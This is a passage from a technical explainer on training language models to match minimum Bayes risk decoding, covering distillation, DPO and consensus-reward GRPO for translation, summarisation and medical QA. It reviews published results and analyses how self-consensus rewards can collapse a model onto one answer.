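With the smaller set of sentences, training on MBR outputs gained only 0.23 points, which is not statistically significant. On German to English, the same method gained 1.54 points. With 200,000 unlabelled sentences from the web, the English-to-German model scored slightly higher than it had with MBR decoding before fine-tuning, but lower than a model trained on about 30,000 human translations. Training on beam search outputs made the model worse, so the gains depend on how the outputs are selected, not only on the extra training.

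MBR decoding raised the score on BLEURT, the metric used to select the student's training data, from 76.8 to 81.1. The student trained on 200,000 sentences reached 77.8, about a quarter of that gain. On COMET, however, the student gained more than MBR decoding did.

Metric bias may explain this. A student can't learn BLEURT errors that follow no pattern across texts, so distillation may filter some of them out. The student can still learn any consistent preference BLEURT has. COMET and BLEURT were trained on the same human ratings, so COMET isn't an independent check. On a newer version of MetricX, the student and MBR decoding scored about the same.

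#### A stronger teacher

PaLM-2, a large language model from Google, was a much better teacher. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on the human translations. The student scored 63.51, close to the 63.76 that PaLM-2 itself got with MBR decoding. When the student was first trained on human translations, it scored 63.62.

MBR outputs were better training data here too. A student already trained on human translations reached 61.61 when fine-tuned on PaLM-2's greedy outputs, two points less than when fine-tuned on PaLM-2's MBR outputs. The greedy outputs themselves scored 63.23, almost as high as the MBR outputs, so it isn't clear why the two sets differed so much as training data.

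Professional translators rated only the fine-tuned models trained on outputs that a reference-free scorer had chosen. The model trained on human translations had 1.183 error points per segment. Further training on its own selected outputs lowered this to 1.099, and training on PaLM-2's lowered it to 1.085. These results support distillation in general but are only indirect evidence for training on MBR outputs.

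#### The limits of repeating it

MBR decoding can worsen the output of a model already trained on MBR outputs. For the student with the smaller training set, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the COMET score from 58.02 to 55.21, while best-of-N with a different scorer raised it to 60.03. Finkelstein and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the utility. They tried a second round of training only with outputs from the reference-free scorer, which lowered the score from 59.63 to 58.06.

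Distillation requires its extra computation at the start. Scoring the candidates for 200,000 sentences took 5.1 hours on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, or nearly eight minutes of one chip's time per sentence. A service that ran MBR decoding with the same settings would use as much computation on its first 200,000 sentences, and would need more for every sentence after that. The reference-free scorer was 109 times faster, even on older chips.

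### Learning from several good outputs

MBR decoding scores all 256 candidates, but the basic recipe keeps only the top one. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Data*, instead trained students on the n candidates with the highest consensus scores. They used PaLM-2 models of several sizes to translate from English into German and Japanese, with BLEURT as the utility.

On English to German, the smallest student, paired with the smallest teacher, scored 65.4 on BLEURT (on a scale of 0 to 100) when trained on beam search outputs. It scored 68.1 when trained on one MBR output per sentence, 69.2 with five and 70.2 with forty. The larger student gained less. With its second-smallest teacher, it scored 78.4 with one MBR output and 78.7 with five or forty. Training on the same number of random samples did no better than training on beam search outputs, so more text alone was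 not enough to improve the student.

Other metrics also improved. On a development set, the smallest student's BLEU score was 19.5 after training on beam search outputs, 16.2 with one MBR output per sentence, and 20.9 with forty. A student trained on one MBR output per sentence might learn an unusual wording as the right answer, whereas forty outputs show which parts of a translation can vary. This may also be why training on forty outputs needed only about a third as many source sentences to reach the same quality.

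A better teacher did not always produce a better student. With forty outputs per sentence, the smallest student scored 70.2 when trained with the weakest teacher and 67.6 when trained with the largest, even though the largest teacher translated much better. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Wang and colleagues got a small further gain by training a student first with a weak teacher and then with a stronger one, but this did not help their larger student.

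To test whether MBR distillation makes a model's outputs more alike, the researchers drew five samples per sentence from each student and measured their overlap. Students trained on one MBR output per sentence gave the most varied samples, and those trained on beam search outputs gave much less varied ones. Variety fell as n rose, which surprised the researchers, who leave the reason open. One possibility is that the forty highest-scoring candidates are all close to the center of the sample, so training on them teaches the student to generate outputs near the center.

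#### When to use the selected outputs

MBR outputs seem better for improving a trained model than for training one from scratch. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024), in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, used PaLM-2 and BLEURT to build a set of about a million selected sentences in each direction between English and German. Using 512 candidates per sentence required roughly 260 billion comparisons per direction. They also had PaLM-2 translate longer passages and selected among those translations with a reference-free scorer, because BLEURT could not process texts of that length and MBR decoding with MetricX would have required too much computation.

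They then trained a translation model with 602 million parameters. When trained from scratch, it learned more from PaLM-2's greedy outputs than from the selected ones. When it could already translate, the selected outputs worked better. After reading examples, the researchers suspected that the selected translations are harder to learn from because they are freer. Training on greedy outputs and then on selected outputs worked better than the reverse order. PaLM-2 also improved when they fine-tuned it on its own selected translations.

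### Learning from the best and the worst

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, were the first to use DPO to teach a model to make the same choices as MBR decoding. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model with 7.1 billion parameters, using 8 or 16 candidates for each training sentence and BLEURT as the utility. The table shows their average results over six test sets for translation between English and Chinese or French.

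| Method | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| MBR decoding, 8 samples | 65.2 | 80.3 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 67.3 | 81.1 |
| Beam search after DPO | 67.0 | 81.9 |

After DPO, beam search roughly matched MBR decoding with 32 samples. As in the supervised fine-tuning experiments, the trained model did relatively better on COMET than on the metric used to rank its training data.

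Distillation could only pass on improvements that MBR decoding made. MBR decoding did not consistently improve translation between English and French for a version of BLOOMZ that had already been trained on human translations. DPO then lowered that model's COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4 on French to English.

Pairing the best candidate with the worst worked about as well as using the middle one too. Pairing every candidate with the next one in the ranking did worse, and with 32 candidates it lowered BLEURT from about 64 to 60.4. Neighbors in the ranking have nearly equal consensus scores, so their order is probably often due to chance.

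#### How DPO can go wrong

A small β allows the model to move far from its starting point. To reach the loss of 0.32 in the earlier example, the preferred output must become 4 times as probable relative to the rejected one when β is 0.7, but about 16,000 times when β is 0.1. Yang and colleagues tested several values on Chinese-to-English translation with a BLOOMZ model trained partly on translations:

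| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

With β = 0.1, the BLEURT score rose by more than 4 points while BLEU and COMET fell sharply. A developer who looked only at BLEURT would have chosen one of the worst models. Yang and colleagues noticed that small values of β led to repetitive outputs. They did not have people rate the translations, and instead cite earlier human evaluations of MBR decoding with BLEURT.

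### Self-training a chat model

Wu and colleagues applied the same method to instructions. They first fine-tuned two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 3,000 example answers from GPT-3.5. They then repeated the following steps three times, with 3,000 new prompts in each round:

1. Generate 12 candidates per prompt with the current model.
2. Compute their consensus scores with Prometheus as the judge.
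3. Run DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates.

The table compares the results with those of other methods. All the models used greedy decoding except in the second row, where the starting models used MBR decoding with 30 candidates. The MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn of each conversation.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
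|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model with MBR decoding | 10.0% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuning on 12,000 GPT-3.5 answers | 6.4% | 9.4% | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Three rounds of DPO, best-of-N pairs | 6.4% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Three rounds of DPO, MBR pairs | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| Three rounds of supervised fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 6.5% | – | 5.51 | – |

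After three rounds of DPO on MBR pairs, the larger model did better with one greedy answer than the starting model did with MBR decoding. The smaller model did so on MT-Bench but not on AlpacaEval. Both did better than models trained on 12,000 answers from GPT-3.5. MT-Bench scores hardly rose in the third round, while AlpacaEval scores were still improving.

Four volunteers made 60 comparisons between the 13-billion-parameter model after three rounds of training and its starting version. They preferred the trained model in 28 (46.7%) and the starting model in 6 (10%), and called the rest a draw. This split would be very unlikely if people had no preference, and it is much stronger human evidence than the same paper's comparison between MBR and greedy decoding. But the starting model had been fine-tuned on only 3,000 examples, so it was easier to improve than a finished chat model.

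The answers also grew longer in every round of DPO on MBR pairs. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but MT-Bench and the volunteers' judgments do not, so longer answers could explain part of the improvement on those two. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. On the mathematical questions in AlpacaEval, the smaller model did not improve and the larger one got worse, perhaps because only about 0.1% of the training prompts were mathematical.

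A separate judge model was not essential. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.52 when it was trained on pairs judged by its own instruction-tuned version, and to 7.55 when Prometheus was the judge. Using ROUGE as the utility brought no substantial gain.

### Why bad examples may help

Wu and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to the contrast between a model's best and worst outputs. This could work because the DPO formula uses the logarithm of each text's probability, which is a sum over its tokens. If two answers begin with the same 50 tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both halves of the bracket and cancel out. Training then acts only on the part where the answers differ, which also explains their different scores.

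Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every token of the selected answer. Suppose all 12 candidates begin with a needless introduction, and the best one then gives a correct explanation while the worst gives a wrong one. Fine-tuning on the best candidate reinforces both the introduction and the explanation. DPO has little effect on the introduction and makes the correct explanation more probable relative to the wrong one.

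A model already produces its own best output fairly often, so training it to imitate that output may change little. This would explain why supervised fine-tuning works much better with a stronger teacher, whose outputs contain things the student would rarely write. DPO can get more out of a model's own samples because it also uses the worse ones.

The comparison by Wu and colleagues does not settle the matter. They tested supervised self-training only on the smaller model, and they used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data for the two methods. They also used β = 0.1 for DPO, the value that damaged the translations in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so the safe range depends on the task and the other settings.

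More recent results also show supervised fine-tuning falling short of MBR decoding. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026), which is mainly about reinforcement learning on consensus scores, a model fine-tuned on MBR outputs had an average translation score of 0.672, compared with 0.711 for MBR decoding and 0.638 for a control model trained on random rewards. On XSum summaries, a fine-tuned Llama model came closer to MBR decoding, with a ROUGE score of 0.353 compared with 0.365.

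### Marking errors in translations

Distillation has also worked for a task whose output is not ordinary text. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the wrong words in a translation and label each error as major or minor. An earlier measure of agreement between two sets of marks gives 0 whenever only one set is empty, even if the other contains just one small error. This makes it a poor utility, since many translations have no errors.

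Their alternative gives each character a severity of 1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 0 otherwise, then compares two candidates' severities character by character. If a translation has 40 characters and one candidate marks a four-letter word as a minor error while the other marks nothing, the total difference is 2. The new utility gives this pair about 0.95 instead of 0.

The researchers ran MBR decoding with 256 samples from Llama-3.3-70B and then used DPO to train the same model on the best and worst candidates. They compared the results with marks made by human annotators:

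| Method | Ranking of systems | Ranking of translations | Agreement on marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.820 | 0.567 | 0.922 |
| MBR decoding, 256 samples | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.932 |
| Greedy decoding after DPO | 0.857 | 0.572 | 0.938 |

The trained model matched or slightly exceeded MBR decoding on all three measures. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that metric bias affects the last column, because the function used to score it was also the utility. The other two columns instead measure how well the marks rank translation systems and individual translations, judged against the human annotations, so the gain in ranking systems is better evidence of a real improvement.

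### What translation developers use

Developers of recent translation models also train on selected outputs, but often select them with a reference-free scorer instead of by consensus. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. To make training data, the developers drew 128 translations per source text from Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the one that a reference-free version of MetricX scored best. They chose source texts for which a random sample had scored much higher than the greedy output, since those were likely to benefit most from selection.

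After supervised fine-tuning on these translations and some human ones, the developers used reinforcement learning. Most of the rewards came from models that don't need a reference, including MetricX again and one that rates how natural the text sounds. Only chrF compared the output with another translation, usually one of the selected Gemini outputs.

Preference training for translation has also moved to reference-free scorers. In the experiments for *M^2PO* (2025), a method that learns from several preference pairs per sentence, the existing preference methods it was compared with all got their reward signal from KIWI-XXL, another such scorer.

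The most likely reason for this choice is that reference-free scoring takes less compute. TranslateGemma's training data also includes passages of up to 512 tokens, which are too long for some of the metrics MBR decoding relies on. Better training data does not seem to be the reason, since in the 2023 experiments with PaLM-2 as the teacher, training on MBR outputs gave a COMET score of 63.51, while training on outputs from the reference-free scorer gave 62.34.

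Some developers still select among candidates when the system is in use. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking of systems in an annual translation competition may favor those that choose outputs with MBR decoding or a reference-free scorer. The final ranking relies on human evaluation.

Training on selected outputs can create the same problem. TranslateGemma scored better than the original Gemma 3 models on MetricX in all 55 language pairs, but MetricX had also been used to select its training data and as a reward. Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter versions in ten language pairs and found fewer errors in TranslateGemma's output in seven. The two models were about equal when translating into German, and TranslateGemma was worse from Japanese to English (13.4 error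 points compared with 11.6). The developers traced that loss to mistranslated names, which learned metrics had also missed in the earlier tests of MBR decoding with COMET.

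## What happens when agreement itself becomes the training reward?

A model trained by reinforcement learning on consensus scores can match or beat MBR decoding while generating only one output. The training also makes its outputs more alike. In the worst case, the model learns to give the same wrong answer every time, because its samples then agree perfectly. Researchers have seen this in models trained on majority votes. In the translation and summarization experiments described here, outputs became less varied but did not all become the same.

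Distillation by supervised fine-tuning or DPO uses training outputs chosen in advance. Reinforcement learning scores the model's current outputs throughout training, so the pseudo-references change as the model does. This lets the model improve beyond its original samples, but it also risks collapse.

### How scores become updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each step, the model generates a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and a reward function scores them. The program turns each reward Rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how far the output is above or below its group's average:

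Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Leaving out a safeguard against very large steps, training maximizes:

(1/G) × Σ (1/|yᵢ|) × [P(yᵢ | x) / P_old(yᵢ | x)] × Aᵢ − β × KL(P, P₀)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in output i, and P_old is the model that generated the group. The sum raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model P₀.

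The rewards usually come from a reward model or from a check against a known answer. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* replaces them with a consensus reward, each output's consensus score within its own group. Consensus GRPO requires a utility and the model's own samples, but no human references, labels or reward model.

The four translations from the first section have consensus scores of 0.675 for a, 0.65 for b, 0.60 for c and 0.425 for d, counting a text's similarity to itself as 1. Their advantages are 0.90, 0.64, 0.13 and −1.66. One update therefore reinforces a and b, slightly reinforces c, and strongly discourages the outlier d. Supervised fine-tuning would have used only a, and DPO would have used only a and d.

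The researchers also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by length. Leaving out the standard deviation matters most when the samples are nearly alike. If the differences between the four scores were a hundred times smaller, GRPO would still give the same advantages, although such tiny differences might be mostly noise. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages would also be a hundred times smaller.

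### Results on translation

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to translate English into Japanese, Chinese and German, with BLEURT as the utility and 32 outputs per group. They tested the models on WMT24 and scored the translations with COMET. In the self-judging baseline, the model graded its own outputs from 0 to 1. The table shows COMET scores averaged over the three languages.

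| Method | Llama | Mistral | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.766 | 0.577 | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.711 |
| GRPO with self-judging | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Consensus GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| Consensus GRPO, Dr. GRPO variant | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
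| GRPO with human references | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.787 |

Training with random rewards, which carry no information about quality, still produced a gain of 0.022, so that much improvement can come from the training procedure alone. Consensus GRPO gained 0.103. Its lead over MBR decoding and self-judging was small, and the translation scores have no measure of variation between runs. The Dr. GRPO variant had a clearer lead. Comparing outputs with human translations instead of with one another worked better still.

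The results differ greatly between the two models, which isn't visible in the averages. For Llama, ordinary Consensus GRPO beat MBR decoding when translating into Japanese but lost to it when translating into Chinese and German. The researchers suspect that the losses came from noise in the pseudo-references and the division by the standard deviation. Supervised fine-tuning on MBR outputs had the best Llama average of all the methods that used no human references, but it made Mistral worse. Its low overall average therefore comes entirely from Mistral, and reinforcement learning may be more reliable, though not always better.

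Self-judging depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. With a different prompt, its average fell from about 0.71 to about 0.46. A consensus reward needs no grading prompt unless a language model serves as the utility, but it still depends on the choice of utility.

MBR decoding can only choose among samples from the original model. Training can make good wordings more common and then build on them, so a single output from the trained model can beat the best of 32 from the original. In the Japanese tests, Consensus GRPO beat MBR decoding with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Llama, and with groups of 8 or more for Mistral.

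No human judges rated these translations. COMET isn't an independent check, since it is closely related to BLEURT, the training reward. One of the researchers' examples shows an error that remained after training. The trained model translated "3 minutes to go..." into Japanese as a statement that something would finish in three minutes.

### Results on summaries and social bias

On XSum, Consensus GRPO raised Llama's ROUGE-Lsum score from 0.362 to 0.410. The Dr. GRPO variant reached 0.416 and MBR decoding reached 0.365. Random rewards lowered the score to 0.329 and self-judging to 0.254. Consensus GRPO scored higher than MBR decoding on 384 of 500 articles. For Mistral, Consensus GRPO and MBR decoding both reached 0.247, up from 0.231.

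Llama's gain was much smaller on BLEURT, where its score against the human summary rose from 0.626 to 0.643. MBR decoding scored 0.646. Training may have made the model's summaries closer in length and style to XSum's one-sentence summaries, which would raise word overlap more than it improves the content.

The researchers repeated the summarization experiment with other Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Most improved, but the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, clearly got worse. MBR decoding had also made a small model worse in the 2021 translation experiments.

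The third test was JBBQ, a Japanese set of multiple-choice questions about people with disabilities, sexual and gender minorities, and physical appearance. In some questions, a stereotype suggests an answer, but the text does not contain enough information to choose anyone. In one, a transgender student and a cisgender woman compete for a place on a women's soccer team. The question is who has a fair chance, and the correct answer is "unknown". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

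| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Self-judging | 27.4% | 46.0% |
| MBR decoding | 31.0% | 48.0% |
| Consensus GRPO | 34.4% | 49.0% |

Consensus GRPO scored highest for both models, but for Llama it beat MBR decoding by only 5 questions out of 500. Each question had three choices, so random guessing would score about 33%, and even the trained Mistral model was barely above that. A consensus reward would also reinforce the stereotyped answer whenever that was the most common one.

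Training saves time overall after a fairly small number of uses. On XSum, training and evaluation took about 5 hours on one A100 chip, while MBR decoding took about 2 hours for 500 articles. The researchers estimated that the two would take equal time at roughly 1,300 inputs.

### Why a model could collapse onto one answer

The following argument is a derivation from the formulas, illustrated with invented numbers. It is not something that the Consensus GRPO researchers measured.

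Suppose first that the pseudo-references are fixed, for example as a large sample from the starting model. Every text y then has a fixed consensus score U(y), and a model that generates y with probability π(y) has an average reward of Σ π(y) × U(y). This average can't exceed the highest score, so the best policy here also loses all variety and always generates the highest-scoring text, which is the MBR output.

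In Consensus GRPO, the pseudo-references come from the model being trained. The average reward is then the average similarity of two of the model's own samples:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × π(y′) × u(y, y′), summed over all pairs of texts

If the utility's maximum score is 1, and identical texts receive it, J can't exceed 1. Any model that always outputs the same text reaches this maximum, whether that text is an excellent translation, a bad one or empty. A learned metric may score some texts higher than others when each is compared with itself, which would favor those texts, though they aren't necessarily good.

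The Consensus GRPO paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the average update points in the direction that increases expected utility. If the utility is symmetric, this is also the direction that increases J. The proof is compatible with collapse because it shows that training raises agreement but doesn't show that text with perfect agreement is good.

The earlier example of two distinct kinds of answer and a rare mixture shows the process step by step. With 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, the scores were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.584, so training reinforces C and discourages A and B. As C becomes more common, more of the pseudo-references are also Cs:

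| Share of C | Score of A and B | Score of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.800 | 0.688 |
| 90% | 0.595 | 0.960 | 0.924 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With fixed pseudo-references, C's lead would stay at 0.12, but here it grows to 0.365 by the time C makes up 90% of the samples. The table assumes that A and B remain equally common. If A happened to make up 60% of the samples early on, with B and C at 20% each, A would score 0.74 and C 0.68, and training would reinforce A instead.

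The same thing happens with exact-match voting. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that for a question with one right and one wrong answer, a majority-vote reward pushes the model toward whichever answer it gives more than half the time. A model that starts right 60% of the time ends up always right, and one that starts at 40% ends up always wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result for more than two answers, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer rises to 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

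MBR decoding also returns errors that the samples share, but it leaves the model unchanged, so a better utility or reward model could still select a correct answer from the samples. After a collapse, the samples no longer include the correct answer.

### How far has this happened in practice?

The Consensus GRPO paper tracked Llama as it was trained to translate English into Japanese. At successive checkpoints, the model translated the same 32 sentences several times each, and each translation was scored against a human one. The average score rose while the variance of the scores fell, mostly between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of 8,176. On 16 XSum articles, the variance fell less.

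One would expect this if the outputs were becoming more alike, but it doesn't measure variety directly, because two very different translations can have the same score. In a second, more direct test, outputs from later checkpoints were increasingly similar to the best outputs from earlier ones. The researchers interpret this as convergence toward high-quality translations, and the rising scores support that interpretation.

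For translation, convergence may be harmless or even useful, since a user usually wants one good version. But the training included little to prevent too much convergence. The researchers set β to 0, which removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so only the small learning rate and limited number of steps kept the model close to it.

Collapse is easier to see in majority-vote training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that had learned to answer 0 to different science questions. Its reasoning reached the correct value of 68.4 grams in one problem and the correct formula in another, but both times its final answer was 0. All the samples agreed, so the model received the maximum reward of 1. Fixed pseudo-references from the starting model would have given this answer a low reward, because the starting model rarely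 gave it.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that majority-vote training can help at first and cause a collapse later. It helps at first because the majority answer is often right and training makes the model give that answer more reliably. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers and proposes a way to predict, before training, which questions do not yet have a settled winner.

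In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) measured the trade-off in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 128 competition mathematics problems. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They then trained the model on its own majority votes, and counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its sampled answers were the same. After 200 steps, 66% to 79% of the problems that had not been close to collapse at the start had collapsed.

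The collapsed model was better at giving a single answer, with accuracy rising from 35.4% before training to 48.1%. But it was worse for users who could check several answers. When another model picked the best of 32, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 52.6%.

Training with other rewards also narrows a model's outputs somewhat. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) explains that training for the highest average reward tends to concentrate on a few outputs even when many others have similar rewards, because common outputs appear in more updates and so are reinforced more often. A consensus reward adds to this effect by also giving common outputs higher rewards.

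### Voting within the largest cluster

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, use agreement as a training signal without constantly updating the pseudo-references. For each input, their system works as follows:

1. Sample 64 outputs and turn each into a vector with a small embedding model.
2. Group the vectors into clusters and keep only the largest one.
3. Compute each remaining output's average cosine similarity to the others.
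4. Run DPO with the highest-scoring output as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

Clustering removes odd outputs that would distort the vote, and it can keep compromise outputs from winning. The preferred and rejected outputs come from the same cluster, so training does not directly discourage outputs from other clusters.

The researchers tested the method on six Llama and Qwen models, training them on the test inputs without the human answers. They compared it with self-judging and with rewarding outputs in which the model has high confidence. The table shows results for the two largest models. BLEU is averaged over translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish, and ROUGE-L is measured on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

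| Training signal | BLEU, Qwen 7B | BLEU, Llama 8B | ROUGE-L, Qwen 7B | ROUGE-L, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| Self-judging | 19.3 | 16.4 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | 13.4 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 23.2 |
| Semantic voting | 20.0 | 22.3 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Semantic voting was not always the best method, and Llama gained very little from it. Its main advantage was that it never seriously damaged a model, while each of the other two methods ruined some. Building the training pairs also took only about 0.1% to 5% of the time the other methods needed.

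Jiang and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the votes, rather than from DPO training in general, by swapping the preferred and rejected outputs. Nearly all the models then performed worse than before training. The votes carried a real but weak signal. For the two largest models, the ranking of outputs by vote had a Kendall correlation of only 0.10 to 0.24 with the ranking by MetricX, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

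The researchers also used the votes as rewards in GRPO, an approach similar to Consensus GRPO. Translation results were competitive on average but fluctuated between runs, and became much steadier when the researchers rounded the scores to five levels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that many small differences between scores are noise, and that rounding keeps the model from learning them. The Dr. GRPO variant's better results in the Consensus GRPO experiments fit this explanation, since that variant also gives small differences less influence.

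#### A measured loss of variety

Jiang and colleagues measured how semantic voting affected the variety of Qwen 7B's outputs. The type-token ratio hardly changed; on German-to-English translation, it fell from 86.4% to 86.1%. But the spread of the outputs' embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning, fell by 13% to 21% on translation and by 11% and 16% on the two summarization datasets.

This is the most direct evidence here that training on consensus narrows what a model writes in open-ended tasks. It also confirms that word counts can miss the change, and they may have missed it in the comparisons of MBR and greedy answers. This narrowing came from one round of DPO, with votes that stayed fixed as the model learned.

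Jiang and colleagues don't expect a serious problem in practice, because developers rarely train a model on its own outputs for several rounds, and users can raise the temperature if they want more variety. But in reinforcement learning, the model learns from new samples of its own output at every step. Raising the temperature also works only while other kinds of answer still have a reasonable probability. If one kind has become a thousand times rarer, a moderately higher temperature will mostly add variation within the kind that is left.

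### Rewarding claims that most answers share

Long answers to medical or scientific questions rarely agree as a whole, but they may agree on particular points. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, built two consensus rewards for such questions as baselines for a method of their own. Both use groups of 16 answers and a frozen copy of the starting model:

- **Response vote:** the frozen model reduces each answer to its main recommendation in at most 15 words. The program groups recommendations that share many words, and answers in the largest group get a reward of 1.
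- **Claim consensus:** the frozen model splits the answers into separate claims and checks which answers support each claim. An answer's reward is the share of the widely supported claims that it contains, where "widely supported" means by at least half the group.

The researchers' own method, SERPO, has a frozen copy of the model write grading criteria for each question and updates them as the answers improve. The table shows scores after 30 passes through the questions. GPT-5.1 graded the answers with the official criteria of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions.

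| Reward | HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, Qwen3.5-9B | ResearchQA, Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 68.6 |
| Response vote | 34.3 | 53.8 | 57.9 | 67.4 |
| Claim consensus | 43.7 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 83.2 |

Claim consensus improved every score by more than 10 points, so agreement can be a useful reward even for long, open-ended answers. Response vote did much worse, probably because it ignores most of each answer and detects agreement only when the wording overlaps.

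Both rewards depend on a vote, so they cannot reward what the samples leave out. If no answer about a new medicine mentions a dangerous interaction, no claim about that interaction enters the pool. If only 3 of 16 answers mention it, the claim falls short of half the group and earns no reward. SERPO's criteria can reward such a rare point if the frozen model identifies it as important.

Both baselines also made the 4-billion-parameter model's answers much longer. Average length grew by 79% to 120% between the first five and the last five passes, compared with about 36% for SERPO. Claim consensus encourages longer answers because an extra claim can raise the reward and never lowers it. The researchers' formula has a term to penalize claims with little support, but they set its weight to 0.

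Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that votes become less informative as the answers grow more alike. If nearly every answer contains the same widely supported claims, they all get nearly the same reward, even when they differ in quality. The smaller model's scores also became unstable in a longer run, where claim-consensus training switched from HealthBench to ResearchQA after 30 passes. The ResearchQA score peaked at 69.9 during the next 30 passes but ended at 63.8.

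### What could prevent a collapse?

The derivation suggests taking the pseudo-references from a frozen copy of the starting model. Then an answer that the original model would rarely give can't earn a high reward just because the trained model repeats it. The trained model would still learn to give one answer per input and would still learn shared errors, but its target would be fixed. Semantic voting and one-round MBR distillation already work this way. The Consensus GRPO experiments did not include this variant, so it isn't clear how much it would lower quality. In SERPO's baselines, the model that checks the claims was frozen, but the votes still came from the current model's answers.

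Another option is to restore the penalty for leaving the starting model. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A and B stay equally common and training uses advantages without the division. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the share of C would rise from 20% to 91% if the pseudo-references came from the current model, but only to 45% if they came from the starting model. With β = 0.35, it would rise to 28% and 26% respectively. A weak penalty may therefore do little once the feedback has started. The SERPO experiments used a weight of 0.001, which is also common in majority-vote training. Hwang and Hwang estimate that this is far too small to prevent collapse.

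They also worked out how large a bonus for rare answers must be. The bonus is c × log(G/k) for an answer that appears k times in a group of G. Near collapse, one answer appears G − 1 times and another appears once. The common answer gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority, while the rare answer's bonus is larger by c × log(G − 1). The rare answer therefore gets the higher total reward only if c is above 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of 8.

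The experiments matched this prediction. With c = 0.6, at most 2% of the mathematics problems had collapsed after 200 steps. At least one of 32 samples was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% without the bonus. But a single answer was right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus, so the bonus removed most of the benefit of training for single answers. When the researchers added the same bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, most problems still collapsed.

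Hwang and Hwang prove, for a simplified model of training, that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change their ranking. It can keep a correct minority answer available but can't make it the top-ranked answer. They also show that raising the sampling temperature during training changes how fast the model collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse.

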